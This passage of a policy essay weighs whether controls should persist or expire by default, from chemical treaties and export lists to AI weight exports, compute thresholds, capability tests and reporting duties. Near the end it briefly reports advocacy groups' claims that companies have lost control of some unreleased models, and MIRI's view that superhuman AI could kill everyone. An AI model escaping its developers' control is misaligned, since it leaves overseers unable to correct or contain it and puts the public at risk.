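The parties can still reopen a listing. In 2023 they banned UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. Two years later they added an exemption for sealant tape and adhesives in aircraft, the first time they had reopened a listing for this purpose. Many of them insisted that the exemption could not set a precedent. Before the decision, a critic interviewed in Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* warned that other countries would try to reopen older bans. It is too early to tell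 whether they will, but an industry that misses the original negotiations now knows that it can seek an exemption later.

A final date can limit repeated extensions. A treaty text published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site, includes an exemption for articles containing two flame retardants. The exemption requires regular reviews but ends "at the latest in 2030" regardless of the reviews' results. To change that date, the parties would have to amend the listing, which is harder than granting an extension.

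The treaty's exemption for DDT has no end date. Countries may use this insecticide against disease-carrying insects where they have no equally good alternative, and the parties regularly review whether it is still needed. In 2025 they found that controlling malaria still required DDT in a few specific settings, and agreed to consider the question again at their next meeting. This seems sensible, because an exemption that ended by accident could leave people without protection from malaria. An exemption should expire by default only if losing it for a while would do limited harm.

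The EU's 2011 directive on hazardous substances in electronics also combines permanent restrictions with temporary exemptions, but it protects companies more from official delays. Exemptions last up to five years for most products, and up to seven for medical devices and monitoring instruments. A company must apply to renew an exemption at least 18 months before it expires. The exemption then stays valid until the European Commission decides, and if the Commission refuses, users get another 12 to 18 months to adapt.

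Companies therefore don't lose an exemption because the Commission is late, but an exemption meant to expire by default can persist for years past its end date. The exemption for mercury in common fluorescent tubes was due to end in July 2016. Manufacturers had applied for renewal in time, so it continued while the Commission considered their applications, and it ended only in August 2023.

Drafters also need to specify when an expiry period begins. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Information related to the interpretation and application of Article 4*, the five-year limit on exemptions caused no difficulty for the original 12 chemicals. After the parties began adding chemicals in 2009, they disagreed about how to apply the limit, and at their seventh meeting they had to ask governments for more information. A calendar expiry date for each exemption would have avoided the problem.

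### Listings that officials must justify

The 2009 American report *Beyond "Fortress America"* proposed putting the burden of justification on officials instead of exporters. To keep an item listed, officials would have had to find each year that removing it "would present a substantial risk to national security". Classified weapons systems would have stayed listed, along with anything the Defense Department had a compelling reason to keep on the list.

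The National Academies committee wanted to start with 128 categories on the Commerce list that no multilateral regime controlled, because the first round would be "arduous". Reviewing them would have required about two and a half findings a week. The report is less clear about which items would come next. Its formal recommendation covers only items that the United States controls on its own, but its explanation refers to every item on every export control list. Including every item would have conflicted with American commitments to the multilateral regimes.

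The committee gave several reasons for the rule. The system had grown piecemeal over almost six decades, and the National Academies found that items rarely came off the lists, even after newer technology had overtaken them. The one exception it identified was in 1995 and 1996, when governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement and loosened controls on computers, integrated circuits and some other goods. It also argued that controls were harming the American military, because some companies avoided defence work for fear that the controls would then apply to their products. Foreign companies had begun to design products without American parts. Alcatel Space, a European satellite maker, announced in 2002 that it would build satellites without parts subject to the American weapons export rules, and launched the first in 2005.

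Officials can easily end up copying a yearly finding from the year before, as the long record of renewed emergencies suggests. To guard against this, the committee proposed an appeals panel of seven active or retired federal judges, three of whom would hear each case. An exporter or researcher could challenge a decision to keep an item controlled, or ask the panel to order an agency to act if the agency had missed the yearly deadline. An agency could also appeal a removal it thought was dangerous. The panel would have had 60 days to hear a case and 30 more to decide it, and the losing side could then take an exceptional case to the president.

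This created a second default, because the agency's decision would stand if the panel missed its own deadline. A backlog of appeals would therefore have helped an agency keep a needless control, provided it had completed its review. The panel would also have acted only if somebody brought a case. A large exporter might have done so every year, but an item sold by two small firms could have stayed listed because neither could afford the appeal. Judges might well have hesitated to overrule officials about a military risk.

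The committee asked the incoming Obama administration to adopt its proposals immediately, bypassing Congress because of what it called "the marked inability of recent Congresses to address this issue". The House Science and Technology Committee promised in response to examine the report over the coming months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Export Controls Now Threaten National Security, Panel Says* took this as support for the report's scepticism about Congress. The House committee held a hearing on the findings on February 25, 2009, recorded in its *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009).

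The administration began its own review that August. In April 2010 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, proposed a new system based on what the Congressional Research Service calls "four singularities": one control list, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. They did not include a yearly end date. Ordinary entries on the Commerce list still have no end date, so the proposal for a yearly one evidently failed. The closest later measure was the 0Y521 series in 2012, which did not change the many older entries.

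The committee had designed the rule so that a president could impose it by executive order, so Congress was not the obstacle. The officials who would have carried it out may have resisted because each finding would have exposed them to blame or extra work, but there is no direct evidence of this. Some critics later gave up on reviewing entries one at a time. The Potomac Institute's *An Analysis of the Impacts of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* found that many of the same problems remained after seven years of reform, and recommended ending the State Department's arms export rules.

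### Stepping down instead of ending

Both supporters and opponents of the 2009 proposal had to think about an item going straight from full control to none. A step-down clause makes a missed renewal less dramatic. For the invented scanner, it might work like this:

1. The government bans exports of the scanner for one year.
2. If officials don't publish a finding that the ban is still needed, exporters may then apply for licences.
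3. If a year later officials have not found that licensing is still needed, exporters may sell freely but must report each sale within 30 days.
4. The reporting duty stays until the government removes it.

If the office never reviews the scanner again, the ban covers year 1, licensing covers year 2 and reporting applies from year 3 on. In year 2, the hostile army could buy scanners only if officials approved the sale, whereas a one-year listing would have let it buy them freely. In year 3 it could buy them, but the government would at least find out. From year 4, when the foreign rival is selling to anyone, the domestic firms would still have to file pointless reports but would not lose many sales.

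In the cost model, suppose that licensing keeps 80% of a ban's protection and imposes 30% of its cost. With the other values from the original example, a ban that changes to licensing at its deadline does better than one that persists if the deadline makes officials act in time in at least 90% of cases, compared with about 98% if the control ends completely. An agency could meet the 90% threshold much more easily, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that licensing keeps 80% of the protection.

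For some technologies that figure would be far too high. Licensing works fairly well for a machine that a company ships one unit at a time, because officials can refuse a suspicious buyer. It gives less protection if officials approve nearly every application, or if a buyer needs only one copy. If a seller reported a sale of source code 30 days later, the government would learn who had bought it, but the buyer could already have passed it on. A drafter could keep the first step automatic and require a decision for the second, so that if officials do nothing, an item moves from a ban to licensing but no further.

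The last stage, the reporting duty, can also stay in force after it stops being useful. Few companies would lobby hard against a short report, so the duty might last for decades and fill a database that nobody reads. An end date would solve this at little risk.

Automatic step-downs seem to be rare in export control, but governments often step down by decision. When China ended its licence requirement for certain drones in 2024, it kept a ban on knowingly supplying them for military use. In December 2024 it generally banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightened its reviews of graphite exports. It suspended those measures in November 2025, but exporters still needed a licence, as CISTEC points out, and a separate ban on supplying American military users remained in force. Unlike under a true step-down clause, the general ban would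 return if China did nothing.

### Controls that return when relief ends

The mineral suspension was one of several that followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. The United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. China suspended six notices issued on October 9, 2025, which had widened its controls on rare earths and added controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), is a single sentence that lists the notices and gives an end date. It does not mention the narrower rare earth controls China had introduced in April 2025, so those continued.

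In each case, the operative clause suspends the control and sets when the suspension ends. Lawyers at Pillsbury wrote in *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* that the legal framework remained intact. They advised companies to keep tracing Chinese materials in their supply chains and to prepare for the controls to return. A suspension therefore saves companies less than a repeal would, because careful companies keep paying for much of the compliance work.

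All of the suspensions came up for renewal in November 2026, and the governments extended every one for about two months.

| Suspended measure | Suspension began | First end date | Extension published | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | November 10, 2025 | November 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's six notices on rare earths, diamonds, batteries and related items | November 7, 2025 | November 10, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
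| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | November 9, 2025 | November 27, 2026 | November 24, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) gives the first Chinese end date for the minerals. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) report the two Chinese extensions.

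US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on September 23 that the US and China would move their trade truce deadline from November 10 to January 10, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He wanted to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal". The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that China welcomed the extra time for talks. Companies waited about six weeks for the American rule, which became public on November 5, and slightly longer for the first Chinese notice. Buyers of gallium had a harder time, because the ban on that metal had a different end date and China confirmed its extension only three days before that date.

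Even the American notice is slightly unclear about when the suspension ends. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) states in one place that the suspension runs "through" January 10, 2027, and in another that it lasts "until" that date. An exporter shipping on January 10 might not know whether the suspension still applies that day.

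This design protects a government against giving up a control and then being unable to restore it. That matters most in a negotiation, where each side wants to keep something to offer or threaten. If talks fail, both sets of controls return automatically, so neither government has to write a new rule or be the first to escalate. The dates also give negotiators regular reasons to meet, but the talks have not yet produced a lasting agreement. A summit in Shenzhen on November 19 ended without a new deal on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The suspended controls will therefore return in January unless the governments act again.

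The weakness of suspending a control is that no one has to review whether it was a good idea. BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 without first consulting the public, and invited comments afterwards. When it extended the suspension more than a year later, it said it had not considered those comments but would in future rulemaking. If the suspension ended in January, the rule would return as BIS first wrote it, including any mistakes that exporters had already pointed out. A drafter could avoid this by requiring the agency to answer comments before a suspended control takes effect again.

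Short extensions make this worse. Officials who have two months before the next date will probably spend them on negotiations and the next notice rather than on rewriting the rule. Companies face the same uncertainty several times a year. A control could also return because an official missed a filing date, and exporters who had relied on the suspension would suddenly risk breaking the law. A 30-day grace period after a suspension ends would prevent most of that harm, but it would also give buyers time to stockpile.

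### What each design does when nobody acts

| Design | Result of inaction | Who must act to avoid it | More likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control persists, exemptions expire | The control applies to users who were exempt | Users who need the exemption, then the body that grants it | Blocking a use that is still justified |
| Control persists only if officials justify it | The item comes off the list | The agency that runs the control | Accidental lapse if the agency is short of staff; a stale control if its findings become routine |
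| Control steps down in stages | A ban becomes licensing, then reporting | The agency, if it wants to keep the stricter stage | Too little protection for a while, then needless reporting |
| Control persists, suspension expires | The full control returns | The government that granted the suspension | Return of a control that nobody has reviewed |

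## Choosing a default for each kind of AI control

An AI capability control limits an AI system based on what it can do, or on a proxy for that, such as the amount of computing used to train it. These controls can go out of date in two ways, and an end date helps with only one.

A restricted capability may become freely available. Suppose a government restricts exports of a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and a foreign company then publishes an equally good one. The restriction no longer protects anything and should end.

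Models below the threshold may also gain the capability. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations because only models that large can find those flaws. Two years later, developers train models that can find them with 10^25. The rule still covers the biggest models but misses many of the dangerous ones. The government now needs a lower threshold, and if the rule simply expires, it loses the coverage it had. An end date leads to a lower threshold only if officials use the review to set one.

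### How fast AI changes

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise work by Epoch AI showing that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

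The fall is steepest at the start, at about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The first review of an AI control should therefore come early. A long first term suits products whose foreign rivals take years to appear, but foreign rivals to AI products appear sooner.

These figures describe the cost of running a model, which also reflects cheaper chips and price competition. A compute threshold depends more narrowly on how much less computing developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices for a given score fall five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a similar figure for the fall in training costs, about threefold a year.

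*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a much higher estimate for "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the computing needed to match an ability that some model already has. This is the right quantity for a threshold. But the discussion there includes several reasons to think 60-fold is too high, and that rate can't hold for long. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 calculations would take about 5 × 10^20, less than a six-hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A rate well above threefold is more believable for the first year.

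Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how soon a capability becomes freely available. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index of overall capability. It also found that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. At that pace, eight points would take about seven months, so either closed models have improved faster recently or the four-month figure slightly understates the lag.

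*How far behind are open models?* supports the second reading. It puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. Even a few months' lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, yet was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

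### A threshold that missed the better model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Two models from 2024 show how quickly such a threshold can fail. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training calculations as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) active for each token (a piece of text), times the number of tokens in the training data.

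| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and release | Meta, July 2024 | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated calculations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25? | Yes | No |

Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek's model was the better of the two, though it used about a tenth of the computing. Within five months, the threshold covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. Much of the saving in computing came from a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token.

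An end date would not have fixed this. If the threshold had expired that December, Llama would no longer have been covered, and DeepSeek's model still would not have been. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 calculations would have covered DeepSeek's model, but also Falcon 180B, a much weaker 2023 model trained with about 3.8 × 10^24. As training methods diverge, no single number separates the dangerous models from the rest. The AI Act partly allows for this, but only if the Commission or the developer acts. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk.

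A training threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses to produce each answer, and reasoning models often do better when they use more of it.

### What follows for each kind of control

| Kind of control | How fast it goes stale | Can a government undo a lapse? | Who would renew it | Default that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export of model weights | Four to ten months for a given model | No | The export control agency | Persistence, with an exit once equal weights are public |
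| Training compute threshold | The right number falls about threefold a year, perhaps faster | Partly | A regulator or legislature | Persistence, with power to move the number both ways |
| Limit tied to a tested dangerous capability | Often under a year for the test | Only while the developer keeps the weights private | A regulator with new test results | Expiry for limits on a hosted model, persistence for a ban on publishing it |
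| Ban on a use | Usually many years | Mostly | A legislature | Persistence, with a scheduled review |
| Reporting and evaluation duties | Years for the duty, months for particular tests | Mostly, but not the missing records | A regulator | Persistence for the duty, expiry for the test specifications |

The estimates of how soon controls on weights and thresholds become outdated are based on measurements, but those for bans and reporting duties are judgments. Someone who expects AI to change policing or medicine completely within five years would choose shorter periods for bans and reporting duties.

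### Export of model weights

A control on a particular model's weights goes stale once someone publishes an equally capable model. If this happens at a constant rate, the lags above imply the following:

| Average lag | Chance of an equal public model within 6 months | Within 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 78% | 95% |
| 6.5 months | 60% | 84% |
| 9 months | 49% | 74% |

Real lags probably cluster around their average, so a control is less likely to be stale in its first weeks than the table implies, and more likely to be stale after a year. On these numbers alone, a one-year listing that expires by default looks attractive. In the cost model, with a 6.5-month lag and officials who do equally well under either default, persistence is better only if losing a warranted control does more than about five times as much harm as keeping a stale one. With a four-month lag, the threshold rises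 to 19 times.

The short lag before comparable models become public limits the damage if a control on model weights lapses by accident. If a comparable model will be public in six months anyway, the lapse gives an adversary only a six-month head start. Nobody can recall weights once they are out, which would normally be a decisive reason for persistence, but the short lag makes it a weaker one.

The value of a head start depends on what defenders would do with the time. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If only vetted organisations had such a model for a few months, they could repair a lot of software. The lag could also lengthen if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. A lapse would then do far more harm, and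 a one-year term chosen for today's lag would be wrong.

The better design is therefore a rule that stays in force but stops covering a model once an equally capable one is public, rather than on a set date. ECCN 4E091, the U.S. export control entry for model weights that BIS never enforced, had such an exit, but it compared models by the amount of computing used to train them. After DeepSeek-V3, comparing test results looks safer. To prevent stale listings, the rule could let an exporter submit evidence that an equally capable model is available for download. The listing would then end after 60 days unless the agency disputed the evidence. If the agency did not respond, only models with a documented case would be released. Officials would still have to watch for models that match on the chosen tests but not on the dangerous ability.

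### Training compute thresholds

A threshold may need to move in either direction. If it is meant to catch a fixed dangerous ability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. It should rise if that ability has become harmless because defences have improved or everyone already has it. Drafters often let officials move it in only one direction.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review this threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation but not lower it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. Greater efficiency is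 mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold, so the Under Secretary might conclude that the threshold should be lowered but have no power to lower it.

The shortfall would grow quickly:

| Years after the bill takes effect | Computing needed to match a model that first took 10^26, at threefold progress a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

By the first two-year review, a developer could match the original model with a ninth of the computing power and have no obligations under the bill. The money thresholds have the same problem. "Large" developers must publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits. Developers count as large if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. As training gets cheaper, more companies could build a dangerous model without reaching the spending threshold.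 The Under Secretary could raise these amounts too, but not lower them.

Other texts handle revision differently:

| Text | Threshold | Fixed end date | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The European Commission, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | None in its official summary | The Under Secretary, upward only |
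| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 2025 | 10^24 | None | The treaty's own technical body |

The Commission's power to change the EU threshold runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the period ends. In effect, the power persists by default, with a scheduled chance to object. This is fortunate, because an end date on the power to revise a threshold is worse than one on the threshold itself. If the power lapsed, the threshold would stay in force and only new legislation could correct it.

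SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the law's main definitions. Legislators don't have to follow the advice or vote on it. If progress is threefold a year, the law's threshold ends up three times further from its target after each annual session in which they don't update it.

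The SAFE AI Act, a draft that three members of the House released in December 2026, includes a provision that would stay effective for longer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Because a limit on the rate of change adjusts as the technology advances, it would still apply to developers as they became more efficient. But it depends on measuring capability reliably, which is much harder than counting calculations. Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only after 18 months. At the current average rate, the cost of reaching a given score would fall about 47-fold in that time.

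### Limits tied to a tested capability

Instead of using compute thresholds, a regulator could test each model and restrict the ones that can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer can't escape this restriction by training more efficiently, because the test measures what the model can do.

Rules based on test scores go out of date as models improve. In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A rule restricting any model that scored above 50% would have covered nothing in March and might soon cover most of the industry.

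Falling costs also make old test results misleading. If the cost of a $1,000 attack fell at the average rate that Roodman and Bye measured, the attack would cost under $80 a year later. A model that testers cleared because the attack was too expensive might no longer deserve clearance.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the clearest use of default expiry in the current American bills. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how they would work in the July version:

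1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and can then suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use for 45 days.
2. With a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order, which expires after 90 days.
3. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a fresh finding.
4. The Secretary must lift an order early once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

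Short terms are reasonable for orders blocking a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Blocking a leading company's main product is very expensive, especially when competitors may catch up within months. If officials let an order lapse by mistake, the government can order the company to switch the model off again. Requiring a new finding also makes renewal less automatic than it is for national emergencies.

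The same terms are dangerous if the order is meant to stop a developer from publishing weights. Keeping a final order in force for a year would take about four renewals. If officials managed each one with 98% reliability, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 8%. At the 70% rate used in the original cost example, it would be 76%. A single lapse could defeat the order, because the developer would have to publish the weights only once. These orders would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so nobody could step in as the president did when the Export Administration Act lapsed.

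Lifting the controls in stages would handle both cases. After 90 days without a renewal, the restrictions on using the model would end, but a ban on publishing its weights would continue until the Secretary decided to lift it. Developers would object that officials might never make that decision. Giving developers a right to demand a retest, with a deadline for the result, would answer most of the objection.

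The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, sets a different default. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing regime in which developers need approval before release, so a model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing. That protects the public if the regulator neglects its work, but a short-staffed office would become a bottleneck, as the BIS licensing office has for chip exporters. Hashim and colleagues mention no end date for MONITOR, the SAFE AI Act or the revised FRONTIER Act.

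### Bans on a use

Some rules forbid a use of AI regardless of what the model can do. The reasons for these rules usually concern rights, so they last longer than any particular technology. The AI Act bans practices such as social scoring without an end date, and requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of banned practices needs changing.

In 2019, California banned police from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras for three years, starting January 1, 2020. The bill's supporters had wanted a lasting ban but accepted the three-year limit to get it passed. A 2022 bill to make the ban permanent failed, and the ban ended on January 1, 2023.

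The case fits Underhill and Ayres's suggestion that sunset clauses help legislators reach a compromise. But supporters gave up a lot, because after winning a majority to create the ban in 2019, they needed another to keep it, against the same opposition from police groups and after public attention had moved on. It is debatable whether this counts as an accidental lapse, since legislators considered renewing the ban and didn't.

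There were two arguments for the ban, and improvements in the software affected them differently. The first was that the software made mistakes. In a 2019 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, a commercial system wrongly matched 26 California legislators to people in a database of arrest photos. Accuracy has improved since, and three years was a sensible time to review this argument. The second was that constant identification would be like making everyone show identification papers whenever they passed an officer. Better software strengthens this argument, but an end date lets the whole ban lapse as if both arguments would weaken together.

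The lapse is mostly reversible because California could restore the ban at any time, but restoring it wouldn't undo a search that has already led to an arrest. Departments also keep footage, so a lapse may expose people filmed while the ban was in force. A use ban that rests on rights should persist, with a review date for the parts that depend on technical facts. An end date is more suitable if the only objection is that a system isn't yet accurate enough.

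### Reporting and evaluation duties

Duties to report incidents and test models burden developers much less than a ban does, so keeping an outdated one does limited damage. Letting one lapse does more harm than it seems to, because a government needs the information to judge whether its other controls are still warranted. Without it, a government that keeps a control while it waits gets no option value from the delay. Congress could restore a lapsed reporting duty later, but, as with the chemical plant inspections that stopped in 2023, it couldn't recover what officials would have learned in the meantime.

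Reporting duties should therefore outlast the controls they inform. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sensibly sets no expiry date for its reporting duties. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers would normally send a quarterly summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

The developer's registration does expire. A large developer would have to renew a disclosure statement every year, and could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current one. If the company forgot to renew, it would lose its permission, but the duty would remain. As with exemptions under the Stockholm Convention, the party that benefits from the permission has to request it.

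The details of testing should not last as long as the duty to test. Under the bill, independent organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This is a good rule, but it works only if someone notices that the methods are obsolete and says so. An end date would work better. If each approved method expired after a year, an assessor would have to show that it still distinguished dangerous models from safe ones to renew it. A missed renewal would do little harm if the assessor had to use another approved method in the meantime.

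### The argument over end dates for AI rules

Adam Thierer, a free-market technology analyst, proposed in 2012 that every new technology law expire after 18 months. He argued that legislators can't keep up with computing and that old rules long outlast the products they were written for. AI has strengthened his argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists an Illinois safety bill, a White House order and a major federal draft within a few weeks that year. Rules written that quickly will contain mistakes, and the FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold is probably one of them.

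One objection to end dates is that they remove a bad rule without producing a better one. They work well when a rule is too strict but badly when it has become too weak, as compute thresholds mostly do. They also depend on legislatures renewing good rules on time, and California and the US Congress have both let contested programmes lapse after a single failed attempt to extend them.

Other proposals would put end dates on limits to regulation. Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed a three-year "national learning period" to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations", along with transparency rules for the most advanced systems. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, according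 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

If Congress then did nothing, the states would regain their powers, so this kind of expiry makes regulation stricter. It also gives companies a reason to negotiate a lasting federal law before the expiry date. Critics can fairly object that three years is a long time to spend learning when an ability becomes downloadable in months, and that the federal government may learn little from states it has barred from acting. Supporters of federal legislation have since moved towards the critics' position. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act gives no end date for its narrower bar on new state rules, but according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

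Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators in September for safety standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable". Their letter doesn't discuss end dates, but its argument supports limits without them. Companies know far more about their unreleased models than legislators do, and the groups say companies have not been fully open about losing control of some of them. If a binding rule lapsed, the public would again rely on promises from the companies that know most and have most to gain. Gersen would answer that a renewal date gives legislators leverage over companies that mislead them. But legislators can use that leverage only if they learn they were misled, which again depends on reporting duties that don't lapse.

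The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, goes furthest. Its 2025 draft treaty would ban AI training that uses more than 10^24 calculations until AI development could proceed safely. The treaty sets no end date for the ban because, if one mistake could be fatal, no date chosen in advance is safe. The reasoning is sound given that premise, because L in the cost model would be so large that no plausible harm from a stale control could outweigh it.

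One objection is that officials may never agree that the condition has been met, particularly if they fear blame for ending the ban. The threshold is also hard to maintain. A training run of 10^24 calculations takes about 80 years on a single Nvidia H100 chip at typical efficiency, so inspectors can look for large groups of chips. If training efficiency triples each year for five more years, an equally capable model would take about four months on one chip. The draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research into more efficient training. A standing limit on computing therefore soon requires a standing limit on what researchers may study and publish, which governments would find much harder to enforce and justify.
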